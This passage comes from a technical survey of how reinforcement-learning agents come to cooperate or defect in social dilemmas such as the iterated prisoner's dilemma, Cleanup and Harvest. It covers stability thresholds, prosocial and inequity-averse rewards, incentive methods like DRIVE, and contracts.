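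Two decades later, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested what they called naive learners, which repeatedly change their policies in the direction that would raise their own long-run reward if the other agent stayed the same. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. After 50 training runs with a discount factor of 0.96, the agents averaged −1.98, so they defected almost all the time. The result was the same whether they computed the direction of improvement exactly or estimated it from play.

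Foerster and colleagues saw the same thing in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move about a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Both agents would gain if each took only coins of its own colour. The naive learners took every coin they could reach, which yields an average of zero points.

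### Which policies can last

Other learners of the same general kind do cooperate. To explain the difference, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, start from a test of whether a policy is stable. They give both agents the same policy and calculate the long-run value of every action in each situation. If the policy's prescribed action is strictly the best in every situation, the policy is stable, meaning that learners close to it move towards it and stay there. If another action is better in even one situation, learning eventually leads them away. The test holds for Q-learning with a little exploration (occasional random actions) and for actor–critic learning, which adjusts a policy directly using value estimates.

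The results below are for agents in the running example that remember one round. C means cooperate and D means defect. The conditions assume that agents explore very rarely.

| A's policy | After both cooperated | After only A cooperated | After only B cooperated | After both defected | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | Always |
| Grim retaliation | C | D | D | D | γ > 1/3 |
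| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | γ > 1/2 |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | D | Never |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | Never |

The threshold for grim retaliation is 1/3, the same as for always defecting against tit for tat, because the defector again gets 3 once and 0 from then on. Win-stay, lose-shift is more lenient. The defector gets 3, both agents defect in the next round and get 0, and then both return to cooperation. Over those two rounds, defecting earns 3 + 0 and cooperating earns 2 + 2γ, so cooperating is better only if γ > 1/2. The general thresholds are c/b for grim retaliation and c/(b − c) for win-stay, lose-shift.

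Tit for tat fails because a learner has no reason to carry out the retaliation. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, whatever happened before. With γ = 0.9 that is a net gain of 1.7, even when the partner has just defected and tit for tat prescribes defection. So the learner moves towards always cooperating, which its partner can then learn to exploit. If γ is below 1/3, the learner moves towards always defecting instead. Two agents playing tit for tat are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by departing from mutual cooperation. But exploring agents also reach situations in which one of them has defected, and they learn which action gives the highest return there.

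Exploration changes the thresholds too. If agents choose at random in 10% of rounds, win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above about 0.65. If they explore in more than about 23% of rounds, it is not stable at any discount factor. Grim retaliation now has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and at 10% exploration γ must lie between about 0.39 and 0.97. The upper limit arises because a partner that has switched to defection still cooperates by accident now and then. A very patient agent gains by cooperating until that happens, since a single round of mutual cooperation restores the earlier pattern. Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit, and its rule returns both agents to cooperation after a mistake.

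These thresholds also partly explain why the naive learners defected. Adding 2 to each of the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used changes no agent's choices and gives a game with b = 2 and c = 1. In that game, win-stay, lose-shift would need an impossible discount factor, above 1. At γ = 0.96, the only cooperative policy available was grim retaliation, which is unforgiving, and agents that started from random policies seldom found it. Experimenters who use this popular payoff table to show that ordinary learners defect should also try a larger benefit.

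Patience seems to have had the opposite effect in the 2017 experiments, where agents with higher discount factors defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. A high discount factor gives more weight to later rewards. In the repeated dilemma, those rewards depend on how the partner responds, but in Gathering they come from the apples an agent can collect after removing its rival. The agents also had no memory and acted only on what they could currently see, so they could not reward or punish a partner's earlier actions.

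Tit for tat does appear when agents learn which strategy to adopt instead of what to do in each situation. Geng and colleagues gave a population 100 strategies, each defined by the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after it defected. An agent's reward for a strategy was its long-run average payoff against the current population. With b = 5 and c = 1, the population first settled on defection, then passed through tit for tat to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. It then cycled between generous tit for tat, always cooperating and a strategy close to the reverse of tit for tat, with cooperation staying near 100%.

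### A path out of defection

Always defecting is stable whatever the discount factor, but Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learners who start out always defecting can learn to cooperate under certain conditions. Economists call this collusion, because sellers who learn to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

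In the proof two agents share one table of value estimates, remember one round, and begin by always defecting. The path depends on the initial estimates being too optimistic. In the running example with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, suppose the table starts like this:

| Situation | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| After both defected | 5 | 8 |
| After both cooperated | 12 | 15 |

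Defecting has the higher estimate in both rows, and also after mixed outcomes. With no exploration, learning goes through three stages:

1. **Always defect.** Both agents defect and get 0, round after round. Only the estimate of 8 changes, falling by 1% per round towards its true value of 0. After 47 rounds it drops below 5, and cooperating after mutual defection becomes the preferred action.
2. **Lose-shift.** The agents now cooperate after both defected, but still defect after both cooperated, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The estimate of 15 begins to fall, because defecting after mutual cooperation leads to a round worth 0. After ten more rounds it is below 12.
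3. **Win-stay, lose-shift.** Cooperating is now the preferred action after mutual cooperation too. The agents cooperate from then on, and the estimate of 12 rises towards its true value of 20.

The starting values must lie in the right ranges. In this example, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 0 and 9.47. If it started at 0 or below, the agents would never leave the first stage. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 9.47 and 20, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. The lower bound of 9.47 is the true value of defecting after mutual cooperation while the agents alternate. If the estimate for cooperating started at 9, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the agents would alternate forever, earning an average of 1 per round instead of 2.

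Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that explore. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are both small enough, the agents leave constant defection with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The guarantee covers reaching either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating lose-shift policy. In their simulations, agents cooperated in most runs when both rates were small, but in none with an exploration setting of 0.2.

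They also tested deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table and nobody sets the initial estimates directly. They first trained the network against a partner that chose at random. This taught it to defect but left it with high estimates, because that partner cooperated half the time. The agent then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01, and it reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

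The proof's main limit is that both agents share one table, so they switch to cooperation in the same round and neither tries it alone. With separate tables, the first agent to switch would cooperate against a defector, get −1, and lower its estimate for cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners nevertheless cooperated most of the time, occasionally changing strategies but mostly playing win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues also gave each agent its own table and started it from constant defection. With b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.999, their agents also moved to win-stay, lose-shift. The result therefore seems to extend beyond self-play, but the evidence for separate learners comes from simulations, and the agents in Geng and colleagues' study were very patient and had a large benefit to gain.

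### False cooperation

Agents sometimes cooperate even where no cooperative policy is stable. Suppose two Q-learners play the single-round game repeatedly but cannot see earlier rounds, so neither can respond to the other's behaviour. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Yet Geng and colleagues found that agents with identical and sufficiently optimistic initial estimates can end up cooperating most of the time if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.42 in the running example.

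This happens because an agent corrects its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both agents prefer to cooperate, they seldom defect, so their estimates for defecting change slowly. Eventually the estimate for defecting exceeds the estimate for cooperating, and both agents switch. With both defecting, their payoffs drop sharply and the estimate for defecting falls quickly. They have rarely cooperated since the switch, so their estimate for cooperating is still high, and they return to cooperation. At an exploration rate of 0.1 the agents prefer cooperation about 97% of the time, and at 0.4 about two thirds of the time. Above the threshold they correct both estimates at more similar speeds, so the cycle stops and the agents keep preferring to defect.

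The threshold does not depend on the discount factor, so even agents that give future rewards no weight can behave this way. Real reciprocity requires agents to value future rewards. One way to test for it is to freeze one agent's policy while the other keeps learning. A sufficiently patient learner keeps cooperating with a frozen partner that plays win-stay, lose-shift, but learns to defect against one that always cooperates. Raising the exploration rate is a cruder test, because enough exploration destabilises win-stay, lose-shift too.

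Settings that look like technical details can therefore determine the outcome. Dolgopolov, in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved for a wide class of Q-learning methods that learning always converges to one of two states, and that whether the agents cooperate or defect depends on the relation between the learning rate and the payoffs. A baseline run with only one learning rate and one exploration rate is weak evidence about what ordinary learners do in general.

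### Why small batches help

When a game has both a cooperative and a defecting equilibrium, learners can move from one to the other by chance. Agents often collect a batch of B interactions and update their estimates from the average. A small batch may contain several rounds in which a partner cooperated while exploring, which makes cooperating look better than it usually is. Such accidents average out in a large batch. Geng and colleagues showed that the noise in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, while the expected time before agents leave an equilibrium grows exponentially with B.

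They tested this in a single-round Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, starting the agents from defection. The smaller the batch, the sooner the agents moved to cooperation. For rare exploration and fairly large batches, the rates of leaving each equilibrium are roughly

- from defection: exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)], here exp[−B/(16α)];
- from cooperation: exp[−B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)], here exp[−4B/α].

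The second exponent is 64 times the first, so agents leave defection far more readily than they leave cooperation. This asymmetry depends on the payoffs. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 3.9 and P = 3, a cooperator risks a lot for a small gain, and the same noise would favour defection. Small batches do not make cooperation stable in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, which has no cooperative equilibrium.

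In the Gathering experiments, "batch" instead means the store of past experience from which an agent learns. Agents with a larger store defected less. In Gathering, the extra experience helped agents more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and in Wolfpack it helped them coordinate.

### Changing environments and larger groups

Defection can also do harm by damaging the environment. Suppose two herders share a pasture. Cooperating lowers a herder's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3 if the pasture is healthy, or by 1.5 if it is degraded. The pasture is healthy in the next round if both herders cooperate and degraded if either defects. Each herder sees the state of the pasture but not what the other did.

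Geng and colleagues found that always cooperating can be stable in this game, though it never is in a fixed environment. A herder that defects once saves 1 now and receives 1.5 less in the next round, so it prefers to cooperate if 1.5γ > 1, or γ > 2/3. In general, γ must exceed c divided by the difference between the two benefits, which is possible only if that difference is larger than c. If the degraded pasture still gave 2.5, a defector would lose at most 0.5 later, and even very patient herders would defect.

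Cooperating only while the pasture is healthy needs just γ > 1/3, but this policy has the same weakness as grim retaliation. One accidental defection degrades the pasture, both herders then defect, and it recovers only if both happen to explore in the same round. In simulations with benefits of 5 and 2, agents that started by defecting learned to cooperate in both states. (A good reputation can make cooperation worthwhile in a similar way, when an agent's next partner is somebody new.)

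Group size weakens the effect, because each agent has a smaller influence on what happens next. Geng and colleagues analysed groups of k agents that pay into a shared pool, with a multiplier r_A in good times and a lower one, r_B, in bad times. The chance that good times end equals the fraction of agents that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. If the drop in the multiplier is large enough that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperation in both states is stable only if

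k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

In their simulations, the multipliers were 2.8 and 1.2 and γ was 0.999, which gives a limit of about 4.4 agents. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. Among agents who interacted in several overlapping groups, those with fewer connections learned to cooperate sooner, because each update averaged over fewer interactions and was therefore noisier.

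The group of five with a multiplier of 3 falls just outside the limit. In bad times the multiplier must still exceed 1 for the game to remain a dilemma, and γ is below 1, so the right-hand side is always less than 3 + 2 = 5. Agents that cooperate only in good times can form larger groups, of up to 20 at γ = 0.9. But once an accident ends the good times, recovery requires a round in which all 20 explore and cooperate at once. The agents need rewards or responses that the basic game lacks to keep a group of that size cooperating despite mistakes.

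## Changing the rewards: concern for others and payments between agents

A designer can change the rewards agents learn from without changing the game or the learning method. One way is to make an agent's reward depend partly on how the others fare, so that it learns to act as if it cared about them. Another is to let agents pay one another, which gives each a selfish reason to do what the others want. Either change can turn a dilemma into a game that ordinary learners solve, but the agents must then share their rewards, payments, or a means of making promises binding, which independent learners normally don't do.

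### A weight on the other agent's payoff

Suppose A learns from its own payoff plus w times B's payoff. In the running example, cooperating costs A 1 and gives B 3, so it changes A's reward by 3w − 1, whatever B does. Once w exceeds 1/3, A always does better to cooperate. (For a general cost and benefit, the threshold is c/b.) With w = 1/2, A's rewards are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
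| **A cooperates** | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| **A defects** | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Both greed and fear are gone, so A can learn to cooperate without memory or patience. An agent with w = 1 maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and developers have also used this objective to train language models.

The weight changes the reward A learns from but not the reward it receives. If B is selfish, B defects, and A loses 1 per round while B gains 3. A will not learn to stop cooperating, because its weighted reward is 0.5 per round, more than the 0 it would get by defecting.

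A weight below 1/3 avoids this problem and can still help when the game repeats. If both agents have w = 0.2, cooperating lowers an agent's weighted reward by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and its partner's cooperation raises it by 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. Win-stay, lose-shift is then stable for any discount factor above 0.4/2.4 = 1/6, instead of 1/2. An agent with this weight still learns to defect against a partner that always defects.

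In a Stag Hunt, even a large weight is fairly safe. In the first version above (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1), A cooperates whatever B does if its weight is above 1/2. A selfish B then gets 4 for cooperating and only 3 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate. A sacrifices reward only while B is still learning, and afterwards gets 4 per round instead of 1. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that in any two-agent game of this kind, one sufficiently prosocial agent makes cooperation the only outcome on which the pair can settle. The proof covers agents that respond to their beliefs about each other and correct those beliefs as they play. In simulations with reinforcement learners, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though it did not guarantee success.

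The result only partly carries over to groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a network, where each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. When four agents were connected only to the fifth, making that central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would cooperate, but when every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. The agents also played a "weak-link" game, in which each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. They coordinated poorly in this game even when all five were prosocial.

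Concern for others also doesn't help if the agents never discover the cooperative outcome. In one grid game, a stag chased the nearest agent, and both agents had to step on it together to catch it. They seldom did so during early random exploration, and the agent being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, so one prosocial agent made little difference. In another game, a plant was worth 1 to whoever picked it young and 2 to both agents if someone picked it ripe. Agents often came across ripe plants by accident, and one patient, prosocial agent made it easy for the other to learn to wait.

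### Guilt and envy

Instead of valuing the others' rewards as such, an agent may object to unequal ones. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of this in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often turn down selfish gains. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to learning agents. If N agents receive payoffs r₁, …, r_N, agent i's utility is

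Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. The α term is a penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and the β term is a penalty for being ahead, which they liken to guilt. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate.)

In the running example, a lone defector is 4 ahead of its partner. Guilt lowers its payoff from 3 to 3 − 4β, so exploiting a cooperator is worse than cooperating with it once β is above 1/4. But guilt does not reduce fear, because a lone cooperator still gets −1 and two defectors, being equal, still get 0, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Envy increases fear because it lowers the lone cooperator's payoff to −1 − 4α. It can promote cooperation only if the envious agent can act against those who are ahead.

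In games with many steps, agents collect their rewards at different moments, so comparing rewards step by step would produce guilt and envy at random. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals. At each step, an agent's total shrinks by a fixed proportion and its latest reward is added. Every agent can see everyone's total.

They tested this on groups of five in two games, both of which researchers still use widely:

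- **Cleanup.** Apples grow in a field, at a rate that falls as waste builds up in a separate body of water. At the start there is so much waste that no apples grow. Agents earn 1 per apple and nothing for cleaning, so each would rather stay in the field while the others clean.
- **Harvest.** This is much like the commons game described earlier, in which a patch picked bare never recovers, except that agents can fine one another instead of knocking one another out of play.

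A fine costs the agent that imposes it 1 and its target 50, in both games. Ordinary learners did badly in both. Guilt and envy had quite different effects:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement when all five agents had it; two of them did most of the cleaning | Small improvement |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

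In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Fining a free-rider does not make cleaning any more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to hold back, and guilt is a poor guide to when, because who is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be. An envious agent fines those who are collecting quickly, at the moment they do it. The apples last longer as a result, but the fines use up much of what the group gains. (The norms that can make punishment cheaper are a separate subject.)

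When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. Without the delay, the signal penalises overharvesting at once, whereas the damage comes hundreds of steps later.

The coefficients also need tuning. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) used the same values in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the agents failed to cooperate because β was too low. In that game's payoff table, a defector gains 1 by exploiting a cooperator and ends up 3 ahead, so guilt removes the temptation only if β is above 1/3. The experiment is therefore evidence that the coefficients do not transfer between games, but only weak evidence about whether guilt could work in this game with a higher β.

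### Altruism combined with fairness

An agent that maximises the group's total has no objection to one member doing all the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a weight on the other's reward with a preference for equality. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

u = (a · r_self^ρ + (1 − a) · r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

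With ρ = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ penalise inequality. If a = 1/2, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 when ρ = 1, the same as returns of 5 and 5. When ρ = 1/2, the unequal returns are worth (1.5 + 0.5)² = 4, while the equal ones are still worth 5. The agents apply the formula to the rewards that follow an action, not to those already received, so they learn from how their choices affect both agents.

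Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed. They ran each method ten times and counted how many of the two agents ended up cleaning regularly:

| What each agent learned from | Both cleaned | One cleaned | Neither cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism with fairness | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| The average of both rewards | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
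| Its own reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |

The agents that learned from the average reward did not achieve the highest group reward, even though they were trained to maximise it. A likely reason is credit assignment. Du and colleagues explain that when one agent does something useful and the other does something useless, a shared reward does not distinguish between the two actions, so the second agent can keep doing useless things. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem. Hughes and colleagues expect the related problem of irrelevant rewards to get worse as groups grow.

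The combined preference also did best in Harvest, with 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the average reward. But Wei and colleagues tuned the coefficients separately for each game and chose different values of ρ, 0.2 for Cleanup and 0.6 for Harvest. In both games, a was 0.3, so each agent gave more than twice as much weight to its partner as to itself. Such agents would be easy to exploit, and these comparisons with other methods involved only pairs of agents with the same preference.

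### Populations with different rewards

Social value orientation is psychologists' term for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. Some people are close to selfish, others care about both sides equally, and a few put others first. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents different orientations by building in preferences for certain divisions of reward between themselves and others. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) report in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* that populations of only altruists earned more reward in total but shared it less equally. They also report that agents trained in mixed populations learned policies that worked well in a wider range of situations.

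Tennant and colleagues ran their own study of mixed populations, using the running example with 1 added to every payoff. In each of 30,000 episodes, all 16 agents picked a partner after seeing everyone's last action, and then played one round. Some agents learned only from the game's payoffs. The others learned only from a "moral" reward, which could be based on outcomes or on a rule. The four prosocial kinds were:

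- **utilitarian**, with a reward equal to the sum of both payoffs;
- **equality**, with a reward that was higher the closer the two payoffs were;
- **kindness**, with a reward of 5 for cooperating with anyone;
- **conditional cooperation**, with a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner who had cooperated the last time it played.

There were also four antisocial kinds, each roughly the reverse of one of these. Every population had eight agents of one kind and one of every other kind.

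When utilitarian or kind agents were in the majority, about 70% of choices were cooperative by the end. This is close to the share of agents with prosocial rewards, 11 out of 16, so the majority seems to have cooperated without getting many of the others to do so. Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, except that they cooperated nearly 40% of the time in the population with a majority of equality agents. The equality agents cooperated only about that often, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation.

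The conditional cooperators learned to cooperate almost all the time, and sooner than the utilitarians. Yet in the population where they were the majority, overall cooperation was only about 60%. They had learned to choose known defectors as partners, because an agent whose partner has just defected cannot break the rule against defecting on cooperators. The rule was reasonable for agents that could not choose their partners, but when they could, the easiest way to follow it was to avoid the cooperators it was meant to protect. The defectors exploited the conditional cooperators round after round, and the conditional cooperators earned less from the game than any other kind of agent.

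### Where the concern comes from

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they assume what they ought to explain. Making agents less self-interested does little to explain why self-interested agents cooperate. Hughes and colleagues raise this objection to training agents on the group's total reward, which they say "assumes away the problem" of how altruism arises in individuals. They defend inequity aversion on the grounds that experiments have found it in many people. This evidence makes inequity aversion a realistic assumption, but the method still assumes it rather than explaining it.

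How much the objection matters depends on who sets the rewards. A company that builds every robot in its warehouse can give them whatever rewards it likes, and need not explain where their concern for one another came from. It still faces a learning problem, as the weak-link game and the lazy agents show. With separate owners, the dilemma recurs in the choice of rewards. Suppose each owner chooses w for its own agent and cares only about the actual payoffs. An agent with w = 1/2 cooperates and one with w = 0 defects, so the owners face the same payoff table as before, and each does better by choosing w = 0. In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, an owner can gain by making its agent prosocial.

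Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to get prosocial rewards to evolve. They added to each agent's reward the output of a very small neural network, whose inputs were the recent rewards of all five players. The agents learned their behaviour within their lifetimes, while a process modelled on natural selection slowly changed the reward networks. Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements in Cleanup and Harvest:

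1. Each agent had its own reward network, which spread if that agent earned a lot. With random partners, this did no better in Cleanup than having no reward network at all, and only moderately better in Harvest.
2. Each agent had its own network, but cooperative agents played with other cooperative agents. This worked very well. It requires a reliable sign of who is cooperative.
3. All five players in an episode used the same reward network, which spread if the group as a whole earned a lot. This worked as well as the hand-made inequity aversion, even with random partners.

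Evolutionary theory predicts the first result, since an agent whose reward network makes it generous earns less than the agents it helps. The third arrangement succeeds because no player in an episode can have a more selfish reward than the others. The experiment answers part of the objection, because nobody had to write the prosocial reward by hand. The networks that evolved for the two games also differed, and a simpler one was enough for Cleanup. But the experimenters built in selection by group success, which is most of what needed explaining.

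A designer can also work backwards from examples of good group behaviour. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, did this for two agents that shared a tree with 16 apples:

1. They recorded 500 episodes of agents acting at random, and removed some apples halfway through each one.
2. They scored each episode by how well the group coped with the loss, taking into account consumption, remaining apples, inequality and how long agents went without food.
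3. They fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to the episodes with higher scores.
4. They trained new agents on this shared reward plus the usual reward for eating an apple.

In tests with new kinds of disruption, these agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than agents with ordinary rewards, and they ate more apples overall. In a larger world with four agents and three trees, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for ordinary learners. The shared reward alone was less useful because some versions made agents so cautious that they hardly ate. The successful version also relied on six features the researchers chose by hand, such as the distance from each agent to the nearest apple. Versions that used the raw state did worse, perhaps because 500 episodes were too few.

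### Paying for cooperation

Payments can work between agents that care only about themselves. Suppose B promises to pay A an amount p if A cooperates. A gains p − 1 by accepting, and B gains 3 − p, so any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off than mutual defection. At p = 2, each gains 1. If A makes B the same promise, the payments cancel out when both cooperate, and the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
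|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each agent now earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Making the promise is also in each agent's interest, because by offering slightly more than 1, an agent buys cooperation worth 3 to it.

All of this depends on the promise being binding. Once A has cooperated, B has what it wanted and saves 2 by not paying. A can foresee this and will defect. Paying in advance only moves the problem, because A can then keep the money and defect anyway. Without some means of commitment, a promise to pay for cooperation is just another promise to cooperate. (In a repeated game, the threat of losing future deals can make agents keep their word, but the same threat could have sustained cooperation directly.)

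### Gifts, tokens and learned incentives

The simplest kind of payment in multi-agent learning is gifting, where each agent has an extra action that gives reward to another agent. Agents are not bound to give, so each has to discover by trial and error that gifts change what others do, which happens only after the recipients have learned from them. Learning to give is therefore difficult for the same reason as learning to cooperate, because the benefit is delayed and hard to trace to the action that produced it.

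Yang and others addressed this with *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (LIO), which gives each agent a second function that sets how much it rewards the others for their actions. The agent adjusts this function by estimating how an incentive will change the recipient's policy, and how that change will affect the agent's own reward. It therefore needs to know, or model, how the others learn. Wei and colleagues report that LIO agents reached a nearly optimal division of labour in social dilemmas.

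Other methods fix the incentive in advance. In one called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a set value x in two phases, a request and a response. Under the payoffs that Altmann and colleagues derive, two cooperators in the running example would get 2 + 2x each, a lone cooperator −1 + x, a lone defector 3 − x, and two defectors 0 each. If x is 1 or more, cooperating gives an agent at least as high a payoff as defecting, whatever the other agent does.

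Unlike ordinary payments, these tokens increase the agents' combined reward. With x = 1, two cooperators have 8 between them, although the game gave them only 4. The extra 4 exists only in the rewards used to train them. This is no problem for a designer who wants a group of agents to learn to cooperate and can alter their training, but two companies trading real money could not create the extra amount this way.

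### When the rewards change

A fixed token stops working if the stakes rise. Multiply every payoff in the running example by 10, and x has to be at least 10, even though the dilemma is otherwise the same. Altmann and colleagues designed a method called DRIVE in which the incentives adjust by themselves:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
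2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. Both agents add or subtract the difference. With several neighbours, the most negative difference counts, so a defector answers to whoever it has exploited most.

Suppose A keeps defecting against a cooperating B. A reports 3, B's average is −1, and the difference is −4. A's reward falls from 3 to −1 and B's rises from −1 to 3, so the two have swapped payoffs. If both cooperate or both defect, the difference is 0 in the long run and their rewards stay the same. A now gets 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and −1 for exploiting it. Against a defector, A gets 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A therefore does better by cooperating whatever B does. The swap works in any prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than being exploited, and exploiting has a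 higher payoff than mutual defection.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in a version of Harvest with twelve. When the rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the larger games. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training, steadily increasing them to about five times their original size in one test and shrinking them to about 2% of it in another. These changes barely affected DRIVE. MATE's cooperation dropped in every case but one, sometimes below that of learners with no incentives. LIO kept its level of cooperation in the four-agent Coin Game but not elsewhere. In a test where rewards rose and fell in waves, DRIVE's cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered.

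DRIVE relies on agents telling the truth. B can raise its own reward and lower A's by reporting a larger loss than it suffered, and the procedure would not detect this. A defector can also avoid the penalty for a while by not sending its reward. If no agent sends anything, they all return to ordinary learning. So DRIVE suits agents whose designers have agreed to install it and do not expect one another to cheat. This agreement is a milder form of the commitment that payments need.

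### Contracts

Christoffersen and others make the commitment explicit with formal contracts. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents based on their actions, and the others accept or refuse. If they accept, the environment enforces the rule. In the running example, the contract could require any agent that defects against a cooperator to transfer 2 to the cooperator, which gives the same payoff table as the two promises above. Self-interested agents accept because they can expect 2 with the contract and 0 from mutual defection without it. Christoffersen and others proved that, if agents can see the full state and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible gives the group its highest possible total reward.

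The agents may divide the total very unevenly. If A makes the only offer, it can add a clause requiring B to pay it 1.9 for signing. B would end up with 0.1, which is still more than 0. The proof also assumes that the contract will be enforced. A platform shared by software agents might carry out the transfers automatically, but someone still has to specify in advance what counts as defecting. That is easy in a game with two actions and much harder in Harvest, where it depends on how many apples are left nearby.

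### What the agents must share

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Weight on others' payoffs, or altruism with fairness | Each agent knows the others' rewards |
| Inequity aversion | Each agent sees a running total of everyone's rewards |
| Evolved shared reward | The same, plus one reward function for the whole group |
| Reward for following a rule | Each agent sees its partner's past actions, but no rewards |
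| Reward learned from ranked episodes | The designer sees the full state and can judge the group's results |
| Gifts | Reward that agents can transfer |
| Learned incentives | The others' actions, and a model of how they learn |
| DRIVE | Truthful reports of rewards |
| Contracts | Actions that all parties can verify, transferable reward and enforcement |

The two delivery companies mentioned earlier could not use most of the methods in the upper half of the table, because they treat their rewards as trade secrets. Even if they agreed to share their rewards, they might lie. Suppose A has w = 1/2, and B says that A's cooperation is worth 3 to it when it is worth only 0.5. A then cooperates at a cost of 1, and together they lose 0.5 each time. B would gain nothing from this lie under binding payments, because it would have to pay at least 1 for something worth 0.5. But A could still lie by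 claiming that cooperating costs it 2.5 in the hope of a higher price. If B's benefit is only 2, they miss a deal that would have helped them both.

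## Learning that anticipates how others learn

Opponent shaping changes how an agent learns but leaves it with its own reward, whereas prosocial rewards and payments change what an agent gains by cooperating. An independent learner ignores how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns, and so how that agent will treat it later. Opponent shaping takes this effect into account. Researchers use the word "opponent" even when both agents could gain by cooperating.

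### One step ahead

Suppose B cooperates with probability q in every round. A cooperates with probability r if B cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects, so r measures how fully A reciprocates. Over a long game, A cooperates in a fraction rq of the rounds. With c = 1 and b = 3, A averages q(3 − r) per round and B averages q(3r − 1).

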